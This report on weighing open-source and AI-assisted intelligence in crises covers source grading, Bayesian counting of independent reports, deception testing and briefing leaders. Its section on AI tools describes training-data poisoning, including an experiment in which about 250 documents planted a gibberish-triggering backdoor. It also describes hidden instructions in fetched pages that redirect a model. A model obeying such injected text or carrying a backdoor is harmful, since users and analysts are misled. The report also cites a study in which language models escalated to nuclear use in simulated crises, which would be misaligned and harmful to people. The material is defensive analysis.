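Accounts differ on whether the Pravda network mainly targets the material that chatbots retrieve or the data they are trained on. Sadeghi and Blachez describe it as getting into retrieved material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, says the network's main aim appears to be flooding training data.

Retrieval is a more urgent danger than training in a crisis, because a model cannot have learned a rumour that began after it was trained. Training matters more for background information, such as what a certain base is for or who usually starts the fighting on a certain border.

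In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how many poisoned documents it takes to affect a model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The poisoned documents taught each model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that models trained on more clean text would need more poisoned documents.

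The experiment did not show that 250 documents can make a model state a false fact. The models produced gibberish after a rare phrase, which is a simple behaviour that a user would notice at once. A false claim about a country would have to appear in answers to ordinary questions, despite everything else in the training data on the subject. The largest model tested was also far smaller than leading commercial ones. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would first have to get them past the developer's filters.

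Some developers filter propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing sites on public and custom blacklists and sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Its developers know of no earlier language model for which state propaganda was filtered out in this way. An agency that uses a commercial model can ask the supplier what was removed.

### Do analysts trust the tool too much?

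Agencies expect analysts to catch what the tools miss, but nobody seems to have measured how often analysts do. Palmieri and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should oversee these systems, but found no evaluation of whether the oversight works under operational conditions.

The nearest thing to evidence in their review is a 2021 experiment by Ranade and colleagues. Ten professionals who look for cyber threats read real and AI-written threat reports, and were as likely to judge the fake ones true as the real ones. The sample was very small, and the experiment tested whether people could recognise a fake text. An analyst may behave differently with a summary from a tool that the agency has approved.

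Two essays in the CIA's journal explain why analysts might defer to AI tools. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) argues that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that models generate many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues that systems that reward speed and easy reading make it harder for analysts to withhold judgment, and that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. If so, an agency will learn little about its tool's harms by waiting for complaints. Both essays are plausible, but neither reports an experiment.

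The invented football match in the Birmingham police report is one of the few documented cases of an AI error getting into an assessment. It shows that this can happen when people defer to the tool or are careless, but not how often it does.

An agency could measure how much an AI summary influences analysts by giving two groups the same file, adding a summary with a known error to one group's copy, and comparing how many in each group repeat the error. Palmieri and colleagues recommend at least 30 participants in such studies. That is a low minimum, because if 6 of 30 analysts repeated the error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 37 percent.

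Some of the people who build these tools are also wary of them. Mulchandani advised treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend" that can offer insight but is prone to making things up. In an interview with Fortune (2024), he also described a "rabbit hole" problem, in which a model's answers become narrowly focused. For example, an analyst whose questions all start from the commander's resignation may never see the notice about the school.

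### Defences and what they cost

The main defences are approved source lists, links to the original sources, grouping reports by origin, limits on what fetched text can make a model do, and regular tests. No agency appears to have published a trial of any of them, so the evidence comes from chatbots, research systems and past cases.

An approved source list restricts the tool to sites that somebody has examined, while a blacklist blocks known bad ones. The chatbot audit suggests that a blacklist might achieve little. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda page in support, so blocking the network might have prevented as few as four. The other 17 must have come from other pages, from training, or from Pravda pages that the chatbot did not cite. Blacklists also miss sites. *TildeOpen LLM* puts the network at more than 190 sites, while NewsGuard's audit covered 150.

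A list of approved sources would have excluded the whole network. But it would have let in the remarks falsely attributed to Qatar's emir, because they appeared on the state news agency's website.

The main drawback of an approved list is that it probably excludes the first eyewitness, such as a person who films tanks outside a presidential palace. An agency can reduce this problem by sending posts from unlisted accounts to a separate queue. A post in that queue can alert staff to check it, but the tool cannot use it as evidence in a summary. The agency then needs staff to monitor the queue day and night.

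An analyst can check a summary and find errors quickly if each claim links to the exact passage in the original language. A link does not prove that a claim is true, or even that the source makes it. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

Even a system that answers from retrieved documents can invent information. Palmieri and colleagues found only one measured rate of invention for an open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4 percent, and it came from a bachelor's thesis that used a private set of documents under favourable conditions. If that rate applied to each claim, a summary with 25 claims would contain one invented claim on average. Opening all 25 links at two minutes each would take 50 minutes, so in a crisis the analyst should start by checking the claims that would change the judgment if they were wrong.

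The tool groups copies by origin by comparing wording, images and posting times and looking for the earliest version. It should show the number of known origins separately from the number of posts, and mark posts whose origin it cannot find. For the Karachi story, this would have shown ten channels leading back to a few posts on X. How much weight independent sources add is a separate calculation, but it will be wrong if it counts copies as sources. The tool may also group real witnesses together by mistake. Two people on opposite sides of a harbour may both write "huge explosion at the port", and an analyst who sees them as one source loses real confirmation. Analysts therefore need to be able to open a group and split it.

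Fetched text can also contain instructions to the AI system, such as a request to leave something out. A language model receives its user's instructions and the fetched page as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions in the page. Developers train models to treat fetched text only as material to read, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Limiting the model's powers is more dependable. If the model that reads web pages cannot delete items, edit the source list or send messages, a hostile page can spoil one summary but not the whole system. This is slower, because a person or a separate program has to approve each action. The delay will become harder to accept if, as Ellis expects, CIA officers manage teams of AI agents within a decade. According to Palmieri and colleagues, researchers have tested agents for open-source work only without hostile material.

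Regular tests with known false items would show whether the other defences work. The agency would put these items into a closed copy of its system, so that none could leak into real reporting. Testers would record whether each item ranked near the top, whether the system counted its copies as separate sources, and whether the summary kept any doubts about it. They would also include true but surprising items, since a tool that rejected everything unusual would otherwise get a perfect score.

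A test of an AI tool has to resemble the work the tool will do. In one comparison cited by Palmieri and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 91 percent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against 72 percent for human experts. In another, models had to sort reports, search for more information and write up a threat, and none did the harder parts to an analyst's standard. Both results predate the models of 2026, which would do better, but a multiple-choice score would still be a poor guide to how well a tool would work in a crisis.

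The agency should ask each question several times, because one correct answer from a model as inconsistent as Gemini 2.5 Flash proves little. It should also use many questions and repeat the test after every update, as with detectors. OSIRIS has relied on several companies' models, and any of those companies could release an update, even during a crisis.

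## Weighing open sources in a written assessment

Even when an item passes every check, an analyst still has to decide how much it should change a judgement. That depends largely on how many separate witnesses there are, because ten reports of an event can all come from one person.

In an invented example, two countries dispute a river border. At 7:10 one morning, a bus driver in the border town of Lesk posts a photograph of eight army lorries at the ferry landing, loaded with sections of a floating bridge. The government across the river wants to know whether an army bridging unit has arrived, because this could be the first step of an attack.

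### Grading the source and the claim

NATO's intelligence doctrine uses a letter to grade a report's source and a number to grade its claim. The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed this system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). The letters in the table follow the definitions in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021). The two scales are separate, so the letter and number in the same row are unrelated.

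| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical, and agrees with some other information |
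| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, but has been right before | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: contradicts other information |
| F | Nobody can judge | 6 | Nobody can judge |

The agency has never used anything from the bus driver, so his letter is F. An F means only that he has no reporting history, and it doesn't count against him. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) explains that a source whom the officer already knows also gets an F if she has never delivered relevant information. The claim gets a 3 because the army has a bridging unit within a day's drive, but nobody has confirmed that it moved. The report is therefore rated F3.

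An hour later, a local news site publishes the photograph. The grade should stay at F3 because the site got the photograph from the driver, though a hurried analyst might change the 3 to a 1, for "confirmed". If a satellite image later showed the lorries, the grade would become F1, a confirmed claim from an unknown source.

Letter grades for source reliability suit agents, whom a service may use for years, better than they suit social media. Most eyewitnesses in a crisis have never posted about anything military before, so they would get an F, meaning their reliability cannot be judged. If a television channel shows a picture that an eyewitness took, the grade should still describe the eyewitness, not the channel.

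Experiments suggest that people use the grades inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to rate reports that carried different grades. The analysts rated an improbable claim from the most reliable kind of source (A5) as less likely to be accurate than a confirmed claim from the least reliable (E1), but as more trustworthy. An analyst could therefore get different answers by asking a colleague whether a report is "accurate" and whether it is "trustworthy".

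Older studies that Kelly and colleagues cite found similar problems. In a 1968 study, people mostly gave matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3, so the number added little information to the letter. In 1975, US Army captains judged the same grades in two tasks, and their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent in a third of cases.

In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) reported two problems with conflicting grades such as A5. Individual analysts interpreted them inconsistently, and different analysts disagreed about them much more than about matching grades. Kelly and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first problem, because when they scored errors in another way, analysts were least consistent on matching grades. But Kelly and colleagues measured whether each analyst gave the same answer twice, so their results don't weaken the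 evidence that analysts disagree with each other.

Adding a few words beside the code, such as "F3: local witness, no reporting history, one photograph, no confirmation", would prevent some of this confusion.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose the army sent a bridging unit to the river in two of the last 20 stand-offs. Before anyone posts anything, the chance that it has done so this time is about 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9.

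The analyst then estimates how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the unit is at the landing, there might be a 60 percent chance that a resident would have posted about it by now. If it isn't, there might still be a 20 percent chance of the same post, because people make mistakes and invent things. The report is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by three. Each further independent report multiplies them by three again.

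| Reports | Odds that the unit is there | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 to 9 | 25% |

The copies add no evidence because the news site would have published the driver's photograph whether or not it was genuine. For each new report, the analyst should ask how much more likely that report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the reports already in hand. A pure copy is equally likely either way.

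Some reports are partly independent. Suppose a journalist drives to Lesk and sees eight covered lorries, but relies on the driver's post for what is under the covers. Her report might be only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together with the post, it would raise the chance that the claim is true to 33 percent, compared with 50 percent if her report were fully independent.

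Reports are also weaker evidence when rumours are common. If the chance of a false post rises from 20 to 40 percent, each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5. Three independent reports would then raise the chance from 10 to 27 percent, about as much as one report did before.

The starting chance also matters. With three reports of the original strength, a claim that began at 2 percent reaches 36 percent, and one that began at 30 percent reaches 92 percent. These inputs are estimates, and careful analysts could easily disagree about them. Counting copies as independent reports is a mistake whatever the inputs are, and it always pushes the chance too far in the direction of the report.

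### Tracing reports to a common origin

By late morning the analyst has four reports.

| Time | Report | Stated source | Sign of a common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:10 | Bus driver's post | His own photograph | |
| 8:05 | Local news site | "Social media" | The same photograph, cropped |
| 9:30 | National television | "Eyewitnesses" | The same photograph, and the driver's wrong name for the landing |
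| 10:40 | Intercepted call by a district official | None | The same wrong name, an hour after the broadcast |

For each report, the analyst writes down who reportedly saw the lorries and how the publisher found out. The analyst then follows the credits back until they lead to a witness or run out. Drawing an arrow from each report to the one it came from makes the result easy to see. Reports with no outgoing arrow are possible origins, and the analyst counts only those.

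Shared mistakes are a better clue than shared facts that two accounts come from the same source. Two honest witnesses would both mention lorries at the landing because both saw them, but they would be unlikely to call the landing by the same wrong name. Real witnesses also tend to differ in small ways. One might count seven lorries and another nine, and their photographs would be taken from different angles.

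Software can group obvious copies, but an analyst may have to call the television newsroom to find out who its "eyewitnesses" were. If nobody answers, the analyst can calculate the chance for both possibilities. It is 25 percent if the channel relied on the driver and 50 percent if it had its own witness. The agency can use the difference to judge how useful an answer from the newsroom would be.

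Reports from different sources are not always independent. Two residents may have heard the same rumour, two ministries may have received the same briefing, or one person may run two online accounts. It helps to ask what single mistake or lie could have produced both reports.

### When secret sources repeat the news

Even a genuine intercept adds support to a public report only if the speaker didn't get his information from that report. A person who doesn't know anyone is listening has less reason to lie, but he may be repeating something false. In the intercepted call, the district official tells his brother that the army has "brought the bridges up". If the army told him, the call might be nine times as likely if the unit is there as if it isn't, which would raise the chance that it is there from 25 percent to 75. If he saw it on the 9:30 news, the chance stays at 25 percent.

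Circular reporting occurs when one report returns through several channels and looks like several confirmations. In May 2025, for example, a foreign intelligence service could have overheard an Indian official repeating the television story that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest, and mistaken it for separate confirmation.

The analyst should first check when the call was made. If it was before the broadcast, the official cannot have got his information from the broadcast, though he could have got it from the driver's post. The analyst also needs to know whether the official's job would give him access to information about army movements and whether he adds anything that was not on the news. A call that only repeats the news is still useful evidence of what officials believe and may act on.

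Other secret sources can share the error. An agent may pass on something from a newspaper, honestly or to seem useful, and an allied service may have based its report on the same post. Satellite images are safer, but their interpretation can rely on the post they are meant to check. Somebody who has seen the driver's photograph may label dark shapes on a riverbank as bridge sections. The agency can avoid this by having an imagery analyst describe the satellite image before hearing about the post.

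Circular reporting can also begin with a secret source. Suppose an official tells a newspaper about the intercept, and the newspaper writes that security sources have confirmed the army's move. The agency's open-source unit collects the article and an analyst counts it as new public evidence, so the agency has now counted the television report a third time.

Secrecy makes these loops hard to find, because the analyst may see only a vague description of the source, such as "an official with good access". The service that collected the report can tell the analyst whether the source could have learned the information from the news, without identifying anyone. If the service doesn't know, the assessment should state what the analyst has assumed.

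### Testing for deception

Independent witnesses can all be wrong if somebody has deceived or invented them. The analyst should therefore treat deception as a rival explanation and look for evidence for and against it, as with any other.

It helps to ask who could have made the item. Almost anyone could repost an old photograph of the bridging unit, and anyone with an AI tool and some views of Lesk could make a new picture that matches the landing. Only the army could put real lorries there for people to see. As AI tools improve, asking this rules out fewer people.

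If someone gains from a report, that is a good reason to check it but weak evidence that it is false. The army might want to frighten its neighbour, a politician across the river might want a bigger defence budget, and the owner of an account might want views, but a true report could benefit any of them as much as a false one.

The most useful question is what else should be visible if the claim were true.

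| Explanation | Lorries on a new satellite image | Fuel, ambulances and artillery also moving | Older copy of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for an attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exercise | Yes | Perhaps a few | No |
| Real lorries placed there as a threat | Yes, in plain view | Few or none | No |
| Recycled photograph | No | No | Yes, if anyone can find it |
| Fabricated photograph | No | No | No |

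The photograph would be genuine under any of the first three explanations, so checking it cannot show which of them is correct. The movement of fuel and ambulances is better evidence of what the army intends, because an army that only wants to be seen has less reason to move them.

Missing evidence counts against a claim only if somebody looked in the right place and could have seen it. Suppose that, given a clear picture, an imagery analyst would spot the lorries 80 percent of the time if the unit is there, and would wrongly report them 10 percent of the time if it isn't. The analyst would then report no lorries 20 percent of the time if the unit is there and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. Such a report lowers the probability that the unit is there from 25 percent to 7. An analyst who had counted the copies as three witnesses would go from 75 percent to 40, and might still recommend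 moving troops.

Even a small chance of organised deception can outweigh several reports. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that the unit is there, a 5 percent chance of a deception campaign, and an 85 percent chance of neither. Suppose also that a campaign would be certain to plant three seemingly separate reports. When three such reports arrive, the chance that the unit is there rises to only 28 percent, compared with 75 percent when the analyst ignored deception, and the chance of a campaign rises to 64 percent. A fourth post would hardly help, because the campaign could plant that too. An image from a satellite company's own archive would be much harder to plant.

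Analysts can also be wrong to suspect deception. Mandel and Tetlock recall the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to the United States. A string of suspicious events made it seem that the Soviets had sent him to spread disinformation. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer involved in the case, concluded that the agencies had not tried hard enough to find other explanations. A theory of deception is especially hard to give up, because its supporters can treat any lack of evidence as a sign of the deceiver's skill. Before looking at new evidence, analysts should write down what would persuade them that there was no deception.

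### Experiments on structured analysis

The Nosenko case led Heuer to develop ways of making analysts consider other explanations. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst puts the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in its favour.

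One of the few randomised trials of ACH involved 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just received half a day of training in it. All of them had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The right answer was the tribe with a 46 percent probability.

ACH did not make the analysts noticeably more accurate. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that 36 percent of the ACH group and 33 percent of the others chose the right tribe. Guessing would have given 25 percent. Only 12 percent of the ACH group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52 percent of the others. Those shares correspond to the 10 percent starting chance at Lesk, and ACH gives no guidance on using them.

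In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave for the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the total averaged 154 percent for analysts who did not use ACH and 177 percent for those who did. The ACH group's estimates were also slightly less accurate. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

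Analysts who used the method were much better at recognising which of the 12 facts were informative. Sixty percent of them also tested how their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 4 percent of the others. These practices did not produce better answers in this trial, but they could make an assessment easier for someone else to check.

In 2010, Heuer had already dismissed calls for experiments. He thought it was common sense that analysts would do better by starting with several hypotheses and looking for evidence inconsistent with them. "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?" he asked, in a post that Mandel and Tetlock quote. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't replicate exactly how the agencies use ACH.

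His supporters can still defend the method after this trial. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only contrary evidence, so the result is better evidence about the training than about the method. The puzzle also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise miss. The instructions also stated that the captured man had told the truth. None of these experiments tested whether ACH helps analysts recognise planted information.

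Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on the puzzle is unlikely to help with real problems, because those are harder. This argument is persuasive for estimating probabilities but less so for remembering to consider deception, because the puzzle contained no deception.

Later experiments raised doubts about the grid's layout. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence in different layouts. With the explanations across the top, as in ACH, 62 percent chose the answer they would reach by counting only the supporting evidence. With the explanations down the side, as in the table for the Lesk photograph, 39 percent did. The grid seems worth keeping, but with the explanations down the side.

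The same researchers found that 66 percent of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets weighed evidence both for and against each explanation, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. Confirmation bias may therefore be less common among analysts than Heuer feared, although the participants, unlike the Birmingham police, had no stake in the answer.

Simple corrections to the analysts' finished estimates did more for accuracy than ACH. When Mandel and colleagues rescaled each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and most of the gain from averaging came with groups of two or three. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so some of that gain came merely from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging also improved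 the analysts' ranking of the four tribes, which it did not do for random numbers.

Training in probability may also help. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that 43 analysts gave more coherent probabilities after brief instruction in organising probability problems. The analysts were tested immediately after the lesson, so the study does not show how long the effect lasted.

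An agency could combine these results with little effort. Two or three analysts would fill in one grid that includes deception, estimate the probabilities separately, and average them after adjusting each analyst's set to add up to 100 percent. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on real intelligence problems.

### What US standards require

US analysts must explain much of this reasoning in the assessment itself. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires them to describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. They should also say what follows if an assumption is wrong, assess plausible alternatives, and identify signs that would change their judgement.

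The directive defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45 percent chance and "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. Counting the three copies at Lesk as three witnesses would change the judgment from "unlikely" to "likely".

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, meaning how good its basis is, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. According to the National Intelligence University, ICD 203 did not define confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues also doubt that confidence and likelihood are separate ideas. An analyst who gives an event a 99 percent chance can hardly have low confidence in that judgement. Readers will learn more from the reason for low confidence than from the label.

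ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite any source that part of their analysis depends on. They should cite the most original version they can use, which at Lesk is the driver's post rather than the television report. If a source may change or disappear, as a post can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

ICD 206 also encourages, but does not require, a short summary of the sources as a whole, identifying which matter most and which support or contradict one another. This is the natural place to note that three reports have one origin. In an emergency, an agency can send out an assessment without full sourcing if it reissues the assessment with the sources within 30 days. In a crisis as short as the one between India and Pakistan, leaders could receive the sources weeks after the ceasefire.

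A newer standard for open sources, ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed in December 2024, applies to all-source assessments as well as OSINT reports, according to Federal News Network. If a company resells or repackages data, the citation should give the data's creator, where it is hosted and any changes made to it, according to Pangea Research. Analysts must also cite any AI tool they used in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution. Under that rule, the West Midlands report would have had to cite the AI tool that produced the invented football match.

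An assessment can meet all these standards and still be wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, lists two other tests that agencies use: whether the assessment was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds both tests, and the standards, imperfect. The standards at least let a reader see where a false public item could have affected the judgement.

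A few sentences on Lesk could meet the main requirements. The leader would then decide whether a 25 percent chance is enough to act on.

> It is unlikely (about 25 percent) that an army bridging unit has reached the river at Lesk. This judgement rests on one open source, a photograph of lorries posted by a local bus driver with no reporting history. A news site and a television channel used the same photograph, so we do not count them as confirmation. An hour after the broadcast, an official made the same claim in an intercepted communication. We assume he was repeating the broadcast; if the army told him instead, the chance rises to about 75 percent. Our confidence is low because cloud has hidden the landing from satellites since yesterday. The photograph may be old or fabricated, or the army may have placed the lorries there as a threat. A clear satellite image showing the lorries would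 raise our estimate to about 73 percent, and one showing an empty landing would lower it to about 7 percent.

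## Briefing leaders who have already seen the material

The written assessment on Lesk gives a 25 percent chance that a bridging unit has reached the river. By the time a briefer delivers it, the leader may have seen the lorries on television and concluded that the unit is there. The briefer then has to address that belief as well as present the evidence.

### What leaders saw and what they did

On 16 March 2026, in the third week of the Iran war, President Trump told reporters that he had seen the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. He had called a general, who told him that the ship was not burning and that nobody had fired at it. Trump called this "my first glimpse of AI", according to the official transcript, *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2026). The fake had reached the president directly, and he learned that it was false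 by calling one person who knew about the ship. This is Trump's own account, and it supported his argument that Iran relies on disinformation. But in it he is also briefly unsure whether his own carrier was burning, which makes it less likely that he invented the story.

Trump then rejected too much, saying that pictures of burning buildings in Qatar and Saudi Arabia were all AI-generated. A few minutes later, he named both among the countries that Iran had hit. In a post reproduced by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he listed the burning carrier alongside a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had damaged five American refuelling planes. He called the report false but conceded that one plane was out of service. It is unclear which carrier video he saw, but according to PolitiFact, one in circulation dated from June 2025 and may have come from a video game.

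Trump's order to send troops to Portland, Oregon, is a better example of a decision that false information may have changed. In 2025 people were protesting outside the city's office of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. ProPublica (2025) found that on 4 September, a night when Trump was watching, Fox News presented footage from 2020 as new. The 2020 protests had been much larger and sometimes violent. On 27 September Trump announced that he was sending "all necessary Troops to protect War ravaged Portland", in a post quoted in Media Matters' *Right-wing media’s dystopian Portland coverage feeds into Trump’s threats*. According to PolitiFact, police and news reports showed that the protests were largely confined to two blocks of a city of 145 square miles. Asked about the city in October, Trump told reporters to "look at the television".

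Even so, nobody has shown that the old footage caused the order. Kennedy, in *Trump may have worked himself into a lather over Portland*, notes that nobody knows whether Trump was paying attention when Fox showed 2020 footage again on 27 September. Trump had also sent troops or immigration agents to other cities with Democratic mayors, or threatened to, so he might have done the same in Portland without the footage. He did have doubts, and said he had asked Oregon's governor whether he was "watching things on television that are different from what's happening".

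Television can also set a leader's priorities without showing anything false. On 31 October 2025, Trump saw a Fox News report about attacks on Christians in Nigeria. Within an hour he was focused on the subject, according to *Trump saw a segment on Fox News* (Treene, Liptak and Britzky, 2025). The next night he told the Pentagon to prepare for possible military action. The violence was real, though it had affected both Muslims and Christians for more than a decade, according to *Trump threatens U.S. military intervention in Nigeria* (Axios, 2025). An official said that no specific orders had yet reached the Pentagon (Creamer Media, 2025). The segment probably explains why he turned to Nigeria that weekend, but any later decision would have drawn on other information.

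| Leader | What he saw | What he did | Evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2026 | Fake footage of a burning carrier | Called a general | None |
| Trump, 2025 | Coverage of Portland, some of it with old footage | Ordered troops to the city | Plausible, but he had similar plans for other cities |
| Trump, 2025 | A report on real violence in Nigeria | Threatened to intervene | Good for the threat; weak for anything later |
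| Khawaja Asif, Pakistan, 2016 | An invented Israeli threat | Issued a nuclear warning | Good for the warning; none for the nuclear forces |
| Ishaq Dar, Pakistan, 2025 | An invented front page | Quoted it in the Senate | None |
| Kiren Rijiju, India, 2025 | An old picture of a naval drill | Shared it on X | None |

Half of these episodes involve one man, who often talks about what he watches and has many reporters covering him. Other leaders may watch just as much but talk about it less. No study appears to have recorded what a group of leaders watched or read and compared it with their decisions. Pulju's practitioners believe that policymakers rely mostly on open sources, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measured result.

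### Experiments on crisis decisions

The newest crisis experiments test AI models instead of people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examines how leading language models behave in scenarios about escalation and arms control. In a King's College London study from early 2026, models turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time in simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). This figure doesn't estimate what a president would do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared human experts with language models in wargames.

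No published experiment seems to have shown officials or officers a false public report during a simulated crisis and measured how many acted on it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The trials of analysts by Mandel, Dhami and Kelly come closest, but their participants judged evidence and made no crisis decisions. Surveys of the general public are easier to run but are a poor substitute, because respondents can't call a general and don't have to live with the result.

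An agency could run the missing experiment at a staff college. Officers would play a crisis game in which one group sees a false video on a mock news channel before the briefing and another does not. If the video raised the share who ordered a strike from 10 to 30 percent, the test would need about 62 officers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A third group could see the video and then hear a correction, which would show how much a good briefing helps.

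### The briefer's task

Without such trials, the order of work below rests on reasoning and on cases.

The briefer first finds out what the leader has seen. Staff can prepare by noting what the leader's usual channels have shown and asking aides what they have forwarded. The briefer should then ask the leader directly, because staff may not know about a private message from a friend. The briefer should go through the items one by one, because a leader who hears only that "there are a lot of fakes around" may do what Trump did and reject real damage along with the false pictures.

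Next, the briefer states what the agency knows and how it knows it, starting with whatever is true in what the leader saw. It may be certain that there was an explosion, likely that a particular type of weapon caused it, and unknown who the attacker was. Covering all three in one sentence will obscure how certain each one is. If three channels showed the same photograph, the briefer should say so.

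The briefer then says when the results of the next check are due and which result would change the judgement. Telling a leader "We'll know more at three o'clock" gives him a reason to wait instead of going back to the television, as he may do if told only "We don't know."

The briefing ends with steps that the leader can reverse, such as sending a drone to look, putting a hospital on standby or calling an ally. Even a step that is easy to cancel may alarm an adversary who sees it begin, so the briefer should say how each one would look to the adversary. Public statements are especially hard to take back. Asif could have deleted his tweet, but Israeli officials had already read it.

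For Lesk, the whole briefing could take half a minute:

> You may have seen the army lorries at Lesk on this morning's news. The channel and the news site both used the same picture, which came from one bus driver. We think there is about a one in four chance that a bridging unit is there. If the cloud clears, we'll have a satellite picture at three o'clock. Until then, we suggest putting the hospital on standby and flying a drone along our own bank, both of which you can cancel.

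Official briefings can also mislead by leaving things out. During the Iran war, military officials showed Trump a daily video of about two minutes of the most successful American strikes, according to an NBC report quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*. One official said "we can't tell him every single thing that happens", The Daily Beast reported. The White House denied that he was getting a narrow view. But Trump first learned about the strike on the refuelling planes from the media, according to Particle News' *Trump Is Shown Daily Two-Minute Iran War Highlights That Emphasize U.S. Strikes*, an automated summary of the NBC report. If that's right, he heard about a real loss from the press and then called the press report false. When staff tell a leader bad news first, he can check television reports against what they told him.

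Briefers also need to be able to contradict a leader without losing their jobs. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American intelligence staff are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence is safe. If she is right, a briefer could have a correct assessment and not share it with the leader.

### When to act

How sure a leader needs to be before acting on a report depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that moving troops to the river in response to a false report would do four times as much harm as waiting when the report is true. If the chance that the report is true is *p*, and the harm from wrongly waiting counts as 1, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − *p*) from acting and *p* from waiting. These are equal when *p* is 80 percent, so the leader should move the troops only if the chance that the report is true is higher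 than that.

If the report is 70 percent likely to be true, acting has an expected loss of 1.2 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.7, so waiting is better although the report is probably true. At 90 percent, the expected loss is 0.4 for acting and 0.9 for waiting, so acting is better. The threshold for acting is the loss from acting on a false report, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from waiting when the report is true. Each possible step therefore has its own threshold.

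| Step at Lesk | Cost if the report is false | Cost of delay if it is true | Act above | At 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the hospital on standby | 1 | 4 | 20% | Act |
| Move troops to the river | 4 | 1 | 80% | Wait |
| Shell the landing | 99 | 1 | 99% | Wait |

The figures are invented, but the pattern applies generally. Reversible steps are useful because they do little harm if they turn out to be wrong, so a leader can take them on weak evidence.

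The threshold also shows which checks are worth waiting for. A satellite image of the lorries would raise the chance at Lesk only to 73 percent, still too low for moving troops. Then adding either a second image whose errors are unrelated to the first's, or proof that the district official in the intercepted call had heard about the lorries from the army, would raise it to about 96 percent. The briefer should tell the leader in advance that one image won't be enough, because the leader may otherwise treat it as the signal to move troops.

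Costs can change during the day. If the army could finish its bridge by nightfall, the cost of delay might rise from 1 to 4 that afternoon, and the threshold for moving troops would fall to 50 percent. The leader should set the costs, because they depend on what he is willing to lose. The analyst should estimate the probability without nudging it toward the threshold.

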